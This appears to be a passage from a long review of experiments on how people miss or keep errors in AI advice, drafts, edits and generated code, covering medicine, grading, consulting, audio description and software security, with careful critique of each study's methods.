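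Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI scores stand because they saw the algorithm as competent. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers answered the questions about competence only after grading, and on average they rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's, even for harsh scores. The AI label also seemed to have more effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, but these differences are uncertain.

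Teachers could work out the fair score from the list of right and wrong answers with almost no effort, so the experiment mainly tests whether they will overrule a score they can easily see is wrong. Reviewers who have to find an error themselves face a harder task.

Both label experiments also vary only what people believe about the source of the advice, but real AI tools differ from colleagues in other ways. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually ask a colleague for advice after looking at a case themselves, whereas a decision-support system may prompt them to look for evidence that confirms its answer. Software can also give advice on every case. An AI tool could therefore cause more errors than a colleague even if physicians responded the same way to identical advice from either.

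### What these comparisons can attribute to AI

The aneurysm study has an unaided baseline, but the other four experiments do not. The differences they report have different meanings:

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Right and wrong suggestions for the same radiologists | Harm from wrong advice plus lost benefit from right advice, and perhaps differences between the images |
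| Qazi and colleagues | Unchanged advice and advice with errors in half of the cases | Harm from wrong advice plus lost benefit from right advice |
| Gaube and colleagues | Right and wrong advice, with an AI or human label | Harm plus lost benefit, and separately the effect of the label |
| Goulas and colleagues | The same wrong score with an AI or human label | The effect of the label only |

None of the four studies can show how many errors people would have avoided by working without AI. Some newer studies come closer, and they use mistakes that AI systems really made.

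### Real AI errors

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested a commercial AI system for breast screening. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same mammograms with it six weeks later. The researchers had chosen a set in which the AI missed 14 cancers and raised a false alarm in another 14 cases.

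On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers also looked at slightly fewer points per second on these images.

False alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. They correctly cleared a median of 21% of the healthy cases that the AI had flagged when they read without AI, and 39% when they read with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but two did with it. The AI had marked three areas on the images, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. These low scores may have reassured the readers.

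The order of the readings might also explain both results. Everyone read the mammograms without AI first. If the readers had become more reluctant to call women back in the second round, they would have caught fewer cancers and cleared more healthy cases. Sánchez reports that the readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong, which makes a general shift less likely. Randomising the order would have been a better test.

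Cusacovich and colleagues avoided this problem by randomizing whether the doctor saw the AI's suggestions in each consultation. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o and a smaller version of the same model suggested diagnoses in all 260 consultations, but the doctors saw them in only 140. The researchers could therefore count how often doctors made the same wrong diagnosis as the AI without having seen it.

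The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations. When doctors could see it, their first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations, or 57%. When they could not see it, the two matched in 19 of 47, or 40%. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (confidence interval −3 to 37), so it could be due to chance.

About 8 of the 29 matching mistakes can be attributed to the AI. At the 40% rate seen without AI, doctors would have made about 21 of them anyway, because doctors and the model often made the same mistakes independently. A provenance count might treat all 29 as propagated errors.

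Overall, the assistant helped. Doctors could give up to three diagnoses, and these included the correct one in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without it. Correct first diagnoses rose less, from 51% to 56%, and that difference could be due to chance. The doctors gained most on difficult cases and did slightly worse with AI on the easiest ones. This pattern is tentative, because the researchers judged difficulty by how the doctors had performed without AI. If doctors did badly on a case by chance, it would look difficult and the AI would appear to have helped more than it did. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

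*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger simulated study with 223 health professionals. In this study too, wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline, while correct AI support greatly improved decisions.

The best evidence on the net effect of AI in real use comes from breast screening in Sweden. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two readers. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. The rate of cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which can include cancers that readers missed, was no worse with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it.

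This result is compatible with the large drop that Taib and colleagues found. An aid can cause some errors and still improve the total, as in Skitka's flight experiment. The Swedish trial measured only the total, so it cannot show how many cancers readers missed because the AI had not marked them.

### Applying the results to everyday work

Many of these experiments contain far more errors than people normally meet at work. Suggestions were wrong for 30% of the test images in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases for one group. The AI was wrong on 47% of the cases that Taib and colleagues used. The experiments may therefore understate how often people miss a rare mistake.

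The low stakes could have the opposite effect, and so could the ten correct suggestions the radiologists in the mammography experiment had just seen. It is unclear which effect is stronger, so multiplying an experimental miss rate by a tool's real error rate would not reliably estimate harm.

Most of the studies are also small. One had 10 readers and another had 13 doctors. The teacher experiment was much larger, but each teacher graded only one exercise.

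The language models in the trials by Qazi and Cusacovich are old as well. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, although how people use them also matters. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which GPT-4o was right in 27% of cases when given chest images, while GPT-5 was right in 76% when given radiologists' written descriptions of the images. The different inputs make this an unfair comparison of the models, but it shows how much the number of errors reviewers face can depend on the set-up.

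Current models' mistakes may also be easier or harder to spot than errors planted in GPT-4o's advice, so researchers would need to test people on those mistakes directly.

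## Experiments with flawed drafts in writing and analysis

In the experiments on diagnosis and grading, people received an answer that they could accept or reject. A draft also sets what the document covers, its order and its wording, and the person revising it works within those choices. To notice an omission, the reviser has to work out independently what the document should contain, which is much of the effort that people use drafts to avoid.

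Accurate drafts can still be incomplete. Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, used a tool built on GPT-4 Turbo to summarise laboratory and animal studies for two applications to start testing drugs in people. An experienced regulatory writer gave every section more than 89% for correctness, but gave the two toxicology sections 32% and 59% for completeness. The drafts never included the dose formulation analysis that laboratory rules require. The researchers, who worked for the tool's maker and the drug company Takeda, reported no critical errors, although their definition of a critical error gives this omission as an example. They did not test whether a human reviser would have added the missing analysis.

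### Novices editing descriptions of videos

Audio description is narration that tells blind and low-vision viewers what is happening on screen. Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, asked 30 people who had never written audio description to describe five short videos each. Each person described one video from scratch and edited AI drafts for the other four. Two of the drafts were rough ones generated from a minimal prompt, and two were better ones based on professional guidelines and more context.

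One cooking video displays an instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. Both AI drafts left it out.

| Starting point | Final descriptions without the baking powder |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Better AI draft | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Rough AI draft | 5 of 6 (83%) |

Nearly all the people who worked from scratch included the instruction. The difference between them and the people with the better draft could easily be due to chance. The larger gap for the rough draft is unlikely to be due to chance, although the researchers offer it as an illustration and may have picked it because it was large. They point out that people with the rough draft were also making many more corrections, which may have taken up their attention.

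Most editors also kept some false details in the better drafts. One draft told listeners to turn the origami paper 45 degrees when the video shows 90, and only one of 13 editors corrected it. Another put a circle in the wrong part of a neuron diagram, and two of 15 editors changed the sentence. Editors did correct a mistake about the direction of a fold. The researchers selected these examples, so the cases do not give an overall miss rate. But editors changed little in the better drafts. By the researchers' index of contribution, 93% of the finished description came from the AI, compared with 67% for the rough drafts.

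Editing also introduced new mistakes. One draft mentioned chili sauce, and a participant changed it to ketchup. The video shows only a red sauce. The word "chili" came from the video's YouTube page, which the model had received but the editors could not see. Showing them that page might have prevented the error.

### Physicians editing replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested experienced professionals on a familiar task, in a study that Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and edited them before "sending" them. More than 100 health systems already use generative AI to help with such messages. Four of the drafts in the experiment contained significant errors:

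- One had a typo in the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One did not recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, according to the medical reference service Epocrates. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that each physician missed, on average, about two thirds of the erroneous drafts. Only one physician corrected all four erroneous drafts.

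Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each erroneous draft unedited. Since 65% to 75% missed each error, another 20% to 40% must have edited the draft but left the error in. These physicians accounted for roughly a third to a half of the misses.

The blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts both left out an urgent warning. Only five physicians caught the problem in the child's case, but miss rates were similar for all four errors. The study therefore provides no evidence that omissions were much harder to catch than false statements, though four errors are too few to settle the question.

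All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have made the same errors on their own. This matters little for the typo, which a physician writing alone would hardly ever make. But some physicians might have mistaken the child's symptoms for a stomach bug even without AI.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use, although all but one had sent at least one reply with an error. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because every physician saw the same proportion of bad drafts.

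### Consultants with a misleading spreadsheet

A much larger experiment does have a baseline without AI. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 trial with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on product-development tasks that suited GPT-4. The other 373 worked on a business case that the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without extensive guidance.

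Consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and notes from interviews with company insiders. The notes contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews, according to Harvard D3's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary by the institute where several of the researchers work.

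The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well.

| Group | Chose the right brand | Average time | Coherence of the recommendation (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and guidance | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Access to GPT-4 raised the error rate from 15.5% to 29.4%, and access with guidance raised it to 40%. These increases of about 14 and 24 percentage points estimate how much AI raises the error rate, on net, on a task where the model is wrong. They do not show how common such tasks are. On the product-development tasks, consultants with AI completed about 12% more of the work, and graders rated the quality of their work about a third higher.

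The guidance seems to have made people more likely to be wrong, but the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. The physicians in Pakistan who followed wrong advice had also taken a course on using AI critically, so the two experiments give little reason to rely on general training.

AI also made the wrong recommendations more coherent. Graders who did not know the right answer scored their coherence at 5.3 out of 10 when consultants had worked alone, and about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher when consultants had used AI. A manager reviewing the AI-assisted work would see more wrong recommendations, and poor writing would less often reveal that they were wrong.

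The consultants could ask GPT-4 for advice, analysis or finished text through a chat window, so this was not purely a test of revising drafts. The score records only whether someone chose the right brand, so it cannot be used to separate consultants who adopted the model's conclusion from those who would have reached a wrong one anyway. A current model might solve the case. The experiment still provides useful evidence of what skilled people do when a generally helpful model fails on a task that looks ordinary.

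### Whether the person or the model goes first

If a draft anchors the person who revises it, people should do better when they think about the task before seeing any AI output. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) ran an experiment in which 393 people read documents about a town's contaminated water and wrote an essay on whether the council should accept the polluting company's offer. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. A chatbot built on GPT-4o was available during the first third of the task, during the last third, throughout or never.

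Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about which documents to trust, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

When people had 30 minutes, those who began on their own tended to write better essays than those who had the chatbot from the start. People with early or continuous access also remembered less of the documents than people who never had the chatbot. With 10 minutes, the pattern reversed, and early access produced an average score of 3.80, compared with 2.75 for no access, presumably because the chatbot could summarise documents that people had no time to read.

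Order may therefore matter more for extended writing than for single decisions, since Fogliato and colleagues found that predictions of re-arrest were about as accurate whichever came first. But the essay experiment does not measure how often people miss AI errors. When the researchers tested the chatbot, they found no case where it misrepresented a document, so participants probably had few AI errors to catch. A low score mainly reflects arguments and sources that people left out. This fits the idea that an early draft narrows what people consider, but they might also have left things out because they read less.

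Zhi and colleagues cite two other experiments that support starting work without AI. Kumar and colleagues found that maths students benefited more from AI explanations when they had first attempted the problems themselves. Qin and colleagues found that people who used a model throughout a creative writing task had ideas that were less original than those of people who used it only in the second half.

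*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) varies a person's position in the process more finely. It divides the writing of a story into six stages, including planning, writing, reviewing and revising, and puts one person at a single stage while AI agents do the rest. Like the other experiments on the order of human and AI work, it was not designed to count surviving errors. Researchers could test directly whether people anchor on errors by planting a mistake in an AI draft, then showing the draft to some people before they write their own version and to others afterwards.

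### Errors that appear when a model edits a person's work

People also write documents themselves and ask a model to edit them, which can make it hard to tell whose mistake a later reader has found. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) simulated such editing with real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, cookery and music notation. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, pairs each edit with an instruction to reverse it. For example, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original ledger, so the researchers can measure the damage by comparing the merged file with the original.

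Each test consisted of ten such pairs, or 20 edits. By the end, the three best of the 19 models had degraded the documents by about 25% on average, compared with only 3% to 6% after the first pair. More than 80% of the damage from these three models came from large failures, in which a single pair of edits lowered the score by at least 10 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one large failure in 38% of its tests, but in the first pair only 6.5% of the time. A user who checks the first few edits closely will often find no serious problem and may conclude that checking is unnecessary. The strongest models also tended to alter content instead of deleting it, so a damaged document could still look complete.

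These are AI-origin errors, even though a person wrote the document. A record that lists only the document's author would wrongly attribute them to that person. Authors may also miss these errors, since they have little reason to reread figures they know they entered correctly. Comparing versions from before and after an edit would reveal one altered number, but it helps much less when the model has reorganised the whole file.

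Nobody reviewed the edits in this simulation, so it shows how many errors a reviewer might face, not how many would survive review. The results vary by field. Of the 19 models, 17 edited Python code with almost no loss. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 14.7% after 20 edits, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%.

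AI editing can also help a person's own mistakes survive. The software company Atlassian ran an experiment in which 903 office workers reviewed a proposal for reducing requests to IT support. The proposal had two deliberate flaws. It included no plan for getting employees to use a new help site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by the number of support requests. Each reviewer received a rough version, a version polished by AI, or the polished version with an "Early Draft" label and a request for feedback.

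Reviewers of the unlabelled polished version were 22% less likely to flag the missing plan and 15% less likely to flag the wrong measure of success. Atlassian gives only these relative figures, so the 22% drop could be a fall from 50% to 39% or from 10% to about 8%. The company reports that the label removed nearly all of the effect, and that polish made little difference to managers or to workers over 45.

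If this had happened in a real office, the flaws would be human-origin errors because they were in the proposal before the AI polished it, so a provenance count would attribute none of them to AI. But reviewers would have caught some of them in the rough version, so using AI would increase the number of errors in the finished work. A net count would include this increase.

### Anchoring or too little effort

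People may keep a draft's mistakes because they barely read the draft, or because it influenced what they looked for and what seemed right. If they make too little effort, stronger incentives or more time might help. If the draft anchors them, having them write something before they see it may work better. Highlighting possible errors could make checking easier but leave the draft's influence just as strong.

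The experiments with physicians and consultants cannot separate these causes. The physicians who sent a bad draft unedited may have skimmed it, or read it carefully and agreed with it. The consultants with AI spent less time and made more mistakes. They may have put in less effort, but AI also makes writing faster, so their shorter times do not show that they checked less. They also had a reason to try, since the bottom 5% of performers lost a recognition that counted towards their bonus.

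Atlassian's result is harder to explain by lack of effort, because reviewers spent 62% more time on the polished proposal and still flagged fewer flaws. They may have spent that time working through the business prose rather than looking for problems, though. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback, so some may have noticed a flaw but kept quiet because the proposal seemed finished. The label's success fits this last explanation, which involves neither laziness nor anchoring.

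People may edit AI text lightly even when they do not know where it came from. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that when authors did not know whether a person or an AI had written an abstract, their edits were about 63 characters smaller on average for the AI-written ones. Trust in AI cannot explain this difference. These authors may have been reluctant to change fluent text, or the AI abstracts may have needed fewer changes.

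The essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues controls for time better than the others. Everyone worked until time ran out, and the early and late groups had the chatbot for equally long, so a difference between those two groups comes from when they had access, not how much time they had. But the memory results suggest that people with early access may have read the documents less closely, so the experiment cannot show whether they were anchored or put less effort into reading.

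Do and colleagues describe a clearer sign of anchoring. One participant, editing a rough draft that described a scene from the film *Tangled*, noticed a missing action and added it. In the new sentence, the participant called Rapunzel "the woman", as the draft did. The participant was plainly paying attention to the scene but still used the draft's wording. This is only one example, and a vague name is a minor fault.

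A stronger test would randomly vary both the draft and the reward for accuracy, and record whether people open the source that contradicts a planted error. If higher rewards removed most of the errors, lack of effort would be the likely cause. If people opened that source and still gave answers close to the planted one, anchoring would be more likely. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) uses part of this design, comparing people's final stories with the AI's first draft across randomised groups. But stories have no correct answer, so this comparison can show how closely people stick to a draft but not whether they keep its mistakes.

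## Experiments with programmers and insecure code

Programmers can test much of a model's code by running it, but insecure code often runs well. A program can do everything its user asks and still let an attacker read other people's data. To find such a flaw, someone usually has to read the code and know what it should contain, so checking code for security takes far more work than checking that it runs correctly.

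Pearce and colleagues used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to generate 1,689 programs in situations that invite security mistakes. Before any human review, about 40% of the programs had a vulnerability. Other researchers then ran experiments comparing how much insecure code programmers submit with and without an assistant, and got conflicting results.

### Three early experiments

The earliest experiments used models that are now obsolete, so their error rates don't apply to current models. The experiments still matter because of how the researchers separated the model's mistakes from people's, and because the findings are weaker than the usual summaries suggest.

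Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, most of them students, two hours to work on a set of short programming problems. They randomly assigned 33 to a group that could query a model from OpenAI's Codex family in a separate window and copy its code. The other 14 worked without it, and everyone could search the web. The table shows how many people in each group wrote an answer with no security mistakes.

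| Problem | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message with a cryptographic key (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only if they are in a permitted folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

On the database problem, the assistant often wrote code that built the command by pasting in whatever the program's user had typed. This allows an SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command of their own. One participant asked for a function to add a row, received code like this and copied it.

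Experience did not always help. A participant with 48 years of programming experience, who had taken a security class, asked the assistant for encryption code. The assistant's code encrypted the message correctly but did not return the authentication tag, which lets the recipient detect tampering. The participant assumed the tag was unnecessary because the assistant had left it out, and submitted the code.

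The evidence that the assistant made people's code less secure is only suggestive. The unaided group had 14 people, so each person counts for seven percentage points. Perry and colleagues found significant differences on some specific mistakes. But when they adjusted for people's backgrounds and for the number of tests, no single problem showed a significant effect, and the result for all five together narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). The database result is also unclear, because the paper's text reports SQL injections at 36% with AI and 7% without, but its table lists 21% for the unaided group.

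Perry and colleagues also watched the screen recordings to see where each mistake came from. On the database problem, 30% of the assisted group made an injection mistake that involved the AI, and 6% made one that did not. Counting mistakes by origin would attribute the 30% to the AI. But the assisted group's overall rate of injection mistakes was higher than the unaided group's by 15 percentage points if the paper's table is right, or 29 if its text is right.

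On every problem, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure than unaided people did. But the most striking comparisons are based on very few people. Among those who wrote insecure encryption code, the average rating was 3.5 in the assisted group and 2.0 in the unaided group, which had only about two such people.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, gave 58 students two weeks to program a shopping list in C, a language in which mistakes in handling memory are easy to make and often dangerous. Half of the students had an assistant that suggested code as they typed. The main result was that assisted students produced critical flaws at a rate no more than 10% above that of the others. The researchers chose 10% as the largest increase they would tolerate, a method borrowed from drug trials that test whether any extra side effects stay below an acceptable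 limit. They measured slightly fewer flaws per line of code among the assisted students.

Assisted students completed more of the assignment than unaided students, with 204 functions that compiled, compared with 139. Those 204 functions contained 451 severe flaws, and the unaided group's 139 contained 290. The assisted students therefore produced 56% more severe flaws in total, but only about 6% more per function. The rate per function seems the fairest comparison because a complete program needed every function.

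To trace the flaws, the researchers logged every suggestion that a student accepted and saved a copy of the file every minute. They used a tool to match the accepted suggestions to the finished program, allowing for edits, and examined 564 flaws in the assisted group's code. Students had typed 63% of the flaws themselves. Another 16% came from suggestions they had left unchanged and 20% from suggestions they had edited. Students had typed 60% of the group's code overall, so the suggestions were about as flawed as the students' own work.

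Even this record does not always show where a mistake began. One common flaw was to store a pointer to an item's name instead of copying the name, so the program could later read memory that no longer held it. Sandoval and colleagues traced this flaw through 24 students' files. For 17 students, it first appeared in a suggestion. The other seven wrote it themselves first. The assistant bases its suggestions on the code already in the file, and it then suggested the flaw to five of these seven, four of whom accepted at least one such suggestion. A count of errors by origin would attribute the accepted copies to the AI, although the students had made the mistake first.

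In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) asked 25 people, nearly all students, to solve one problem in C with Copilot and another without it. Security scores ran from 0 to 100. On the easier problem, a sign-in function, the median was 82 with or without Copilot. On the harder one, a program to process a file of transactions, the median was 54 with Copilot and 42 without.

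This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36), with only 18 valid solutions to the harder problem, although later papers cite it as a security gain on complex tasks. Asare and colleagues suggest that people struggling to finish stop thinking about security, while the quality of Copilot's suggestions does not fall under pressure, which is plausible but untested. The researchers could not tell whether a flaw came from Copilot or the participant, because people had edited the suggestions so much that a flaw often became visible only in the finished file.

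### Professional developers and Copilot

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, recruited 44 professional Java developers through a freelancing site. Each developer completed one task with Copilot, which ran on GPT-4o at the time, and a different task without AI. The researchers varied which task each developer did with Copilot and which task came first. They also told the developers that they would judge the code on both whether it worked and whether it was secure.

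Both tasks used security APIs, ready-made components that programmers often set up wrongly. In the simpler task, developers opened an encrypted connection to a server. In the harder one, they used Google's system for letting users grant access without sharing a password to write part of a desktop program that counts a user's unread Gmail messages.

| Outcome | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
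| Connection task: working programs | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Connection task: average time | 14 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Gmail task: working programs | 20 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Gmail task: average time | 23 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Fully secure programs, both tasks | 0 | 0 |
| Developers who agreed their code was secure, both tasks | 31 of 44 | 31 of 44 |
| Developers who said it was not secure, both tasks | 3 of 44 | 8 of 44 |

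Copilot clearly helped developers finish the harder task but made no significant difference to security. On the connection task, 18 developers with Copilot and 19 without it allowed an outdated version of the encryption protocol. On the Gmail task, the only developers who left some of the communication unencrypted were two who worked without Copilot. Several protections were missing from every program the researchers reviewed.

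The number of insecure programs that work may matter more than the average security of the code. Developers produced 20 working Gmail programs with Copilot and 10 without it, and none of the 30 was secure. Broken programs rarely reach users, so a company could end up with more insecure software in use even if AI made no individual program less secure.

The developers' confidence was mostly misplaced, but Copilot does not seem to be the reason, since equal numbers believed their code was secure with and without it. Fewer developers recognised that their code was insecure when they used Copilot, but that difference could be due to chance. Perry and colleagues, by contrast, found that programmers with an assistant were more confident, so assistants may inflate confidence in some settings.

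Only seven of the 44 developers mentioned security in their prompts, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. One of the other two got a Gmail program working and then asked Copilot to review it for security. Copilot recommended storing credentials more safely, which could have helped fix one of the program's flaws, but the developer finished the task without acting on the advice.

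Mousavi and colleagues later tested whether asking for secure code would have helped. They added a request to improve the code "based on security best practices" to 38 saved conversations. Copilot corrected the outdated protocol in 13 of 14 cases, but it added a missing check of the server's name in only 42% of cases. It neither fixed nor mentioned three of the flaws in the Gmail programs. A general request for security would therefore have removed some errors, but developers would have had to know about the others already to get them fixed.

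### One flaw from suggestion to submission

When a program opens an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate. The program should check that a trusted authority issued the certificate and that it belongs to the right server. Java checks the issuer by default, but a programmer can replace this check with one that accepts every certificate. The connection still works and is still encrypted, so a functional test would pass. But an attacker could pose as the server and read everything the program sends.

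The other developer who deliberately brought up security told Copilot to act as a "tech architect and security expert" and write the connection code. Copilot's code accepted every certificate, although the response included advice to replace that part before real use. The developer then asked Copilot to double-check the code for security, and it restored Java's default check.

The AI introduced the error of accepting every certificate, and the second prompt removed it. The code still did not check that the certificate belonged to the right server, so an attacker with a valid certificate for a different site could exploit it. Every submission for the connection task had this omission, including those that developers wrote alone.

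In the final submissions, code from one assisted developer and two unaided developers accepted every certificate. The net count for this flaw is therefore minus one, far too small a difference to show that Copilot helped. The net count for the missing check of the server's name is zero, even if some of those omissions would be attributed to Copilot in a provenance count.

The experiment may understate how often programmers write code that accepts every certificate. The researchers set up each computer so that Java's default check would succeed. On a real project, a programmer whose test server fails the check may be tempted to turn the check off.

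### Why the results differ

Egli and Balebako (2026) argue in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* that findings on AI and code security often conflict because researchers use inconsistent methods and contexts. The user studies also have conflicting findings, and they differ in method and context.

In the largest of these experiments, 159 developers built the accounts and link-management features of a small web application without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini, or with the paid version (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*). Neither version of Gemini had a significant effect on the security of the code, but developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code.

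| Experiment | People | Task | Measure of security | Effect of AI on security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Five short problems in three languages | Whether each answer was secure | Worse on four of five problems |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | A shopping list in C | Flaws per line and per function | Little difference |
| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly students | Two problems in C | Share of possible flaws avoided | No significant difference |
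| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Two tasks in Java | Presence of known flaws | No significant difference |
| Jost and colleagues | 159, mostly freelance or industry developers | A web application in Python | Score from 0 to 5 | No significant difference |

One likely reason the results conflict is that unaided participants did better in some studies than in others. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, 43% of unaided people wrote fully secure encryption code. Some participants who solved the folder problem securely had found the right method on the web, a search that people with an assistant may have skipped. In the study by Mousavi and colleagues, no developer wrote a fully secure program alone, so an assistant had less room to make the results worse.

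An assistant also has little influence if people do not use its code. On the C problem in the experiment by Perry and colleagues, the model kept returning code in other languages, and no participant copied its output directly. This was the only problem on which the assisted group did not do worse.

Skill matters too, but general experience is only a rough guide to it. On the database problem, people with security experience copied 7% of the assistant's outputs, while people without it copied 25%. But the professionals in Mousavi and colleagues' study all missed the same protections. Knowing about the particular flaw may matter more than having written a lot of code.

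Some of the comparisons also leave out programs that failed. Mousavi and colleagues assessed security only in programs that worked or nearly worked, which on the Gmail task excluded more unaided developers than assisted ones. Experienced programmers were more likely to finish, so the unaided developers who remained were probably more skilled than the assisted ones. This could hide a security benefit of Copilot. Egli and Balebako recommend testing whether code works before assessing its security. That avoids counting code that does nothing as secure, but it can make randomly assigned groups unequal. Reporting the share of all participants who wrote working, secure code would avoid both problems.

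Finally, most of the experiments were too small to detect anything but a large effect. Jost and colleagues did choose their sample size in advance to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but they could easily have missed a small one. Together, the five experiments are compatible with modest harm on some tasks and modest benefit on others. They do not support the general claim that AI assistants make programmers write less secure code.

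### When an agent writes most of the code

In the experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, the assistant suggested at most about 250 characters at a time, so students could read each suggestion before accepting it. A coding agent plans a program, writes whole files, installs other people's software and runs the result. The user may not see the code until it is finished, and may not read it even then.

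For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, an agent then running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks did not mention security, but the engineers had just discussed it in their interviews. Even so, the researchers report that none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, although another passage implies that two did. Only two caught a security problem that the task had not pointed out.

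One of the two engineers was reviewing code the agent had written to let users update their profiles. The code took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could change another person's profile by entering that person's ID. The engineer noticed this immediately. The other engineer finished the task and then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The agent raised a type of attack the engineer had not considered.

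Bappy and colleagues conclude that agents move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. This could matter because, in the profile example, a programmer who writes the function has to decide where the user's identity comes from, and may think about security while deciding. A reviewer sees working code with that choice already made, and has to recognise that it was a choice. One engineer admitted to becoming "lazy with AI tools" and no longer reading line by line.

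The study cannot show that agents caused this change, because every participant used one. The unaided developers in the study by Mousavi and colleagues also overlooked security. The stakes were also low, and one engineer who was satisfied with the agent's output said it would not have been good enough at work.

Bappy and colleagues also report that experience did not predict who caught problems, which seems to contradict Jost and colleagues. But only two people caught any, and none of the engineers had more than five years' experience, so the study could hardly have detected a link to experience.

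Some of the engineers had developed their own precautions. One had removed the agent's permission to change files, and another preferred to approve each change separately. The researchers describe these habits as effective, but they did not measure whether engineers who used them let fewer flaws through.

In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) tested how the initial request affects the work of newer agents. Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex CLI (running GPT-5.5) built web applications from 100 specifications, with and without a paragraph of security requirements in the prompt. Automated scanners reported about a third fewer problems per application when the prompt included the paragraph, and the reduction was similar for both agents. No person reviewed the 400 applications, and Andročec did not confirm that attackers could exploit the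 reported problems.

The paragraph also changed where a reviewer would need to look. Serious problems in the code the agents wrote fell by nearly half. But the agents declared about twice as many outside software packages, partly because they added login features to applications that had no users, and those packages brought more warnings about serious known vulnerabilities. A developer could read every line the agent had written and miss all of these vulnerabilities, because they were in the packages.

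## Experiments on expertise, time pressure and the cost of checking

One of the engineers who worked with a coding agent admitted that they no longer read its code line by line. That may be a reasonable choice, since reading takes time on every program but helps only when there is a mistake to find. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is often a choice of this kind rather than an unavoidable bias. In their cost-benefit account, people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the effortless option of accepting the AI's answer.

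### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues set out the account in words. In a simple version, someone checks an output when:

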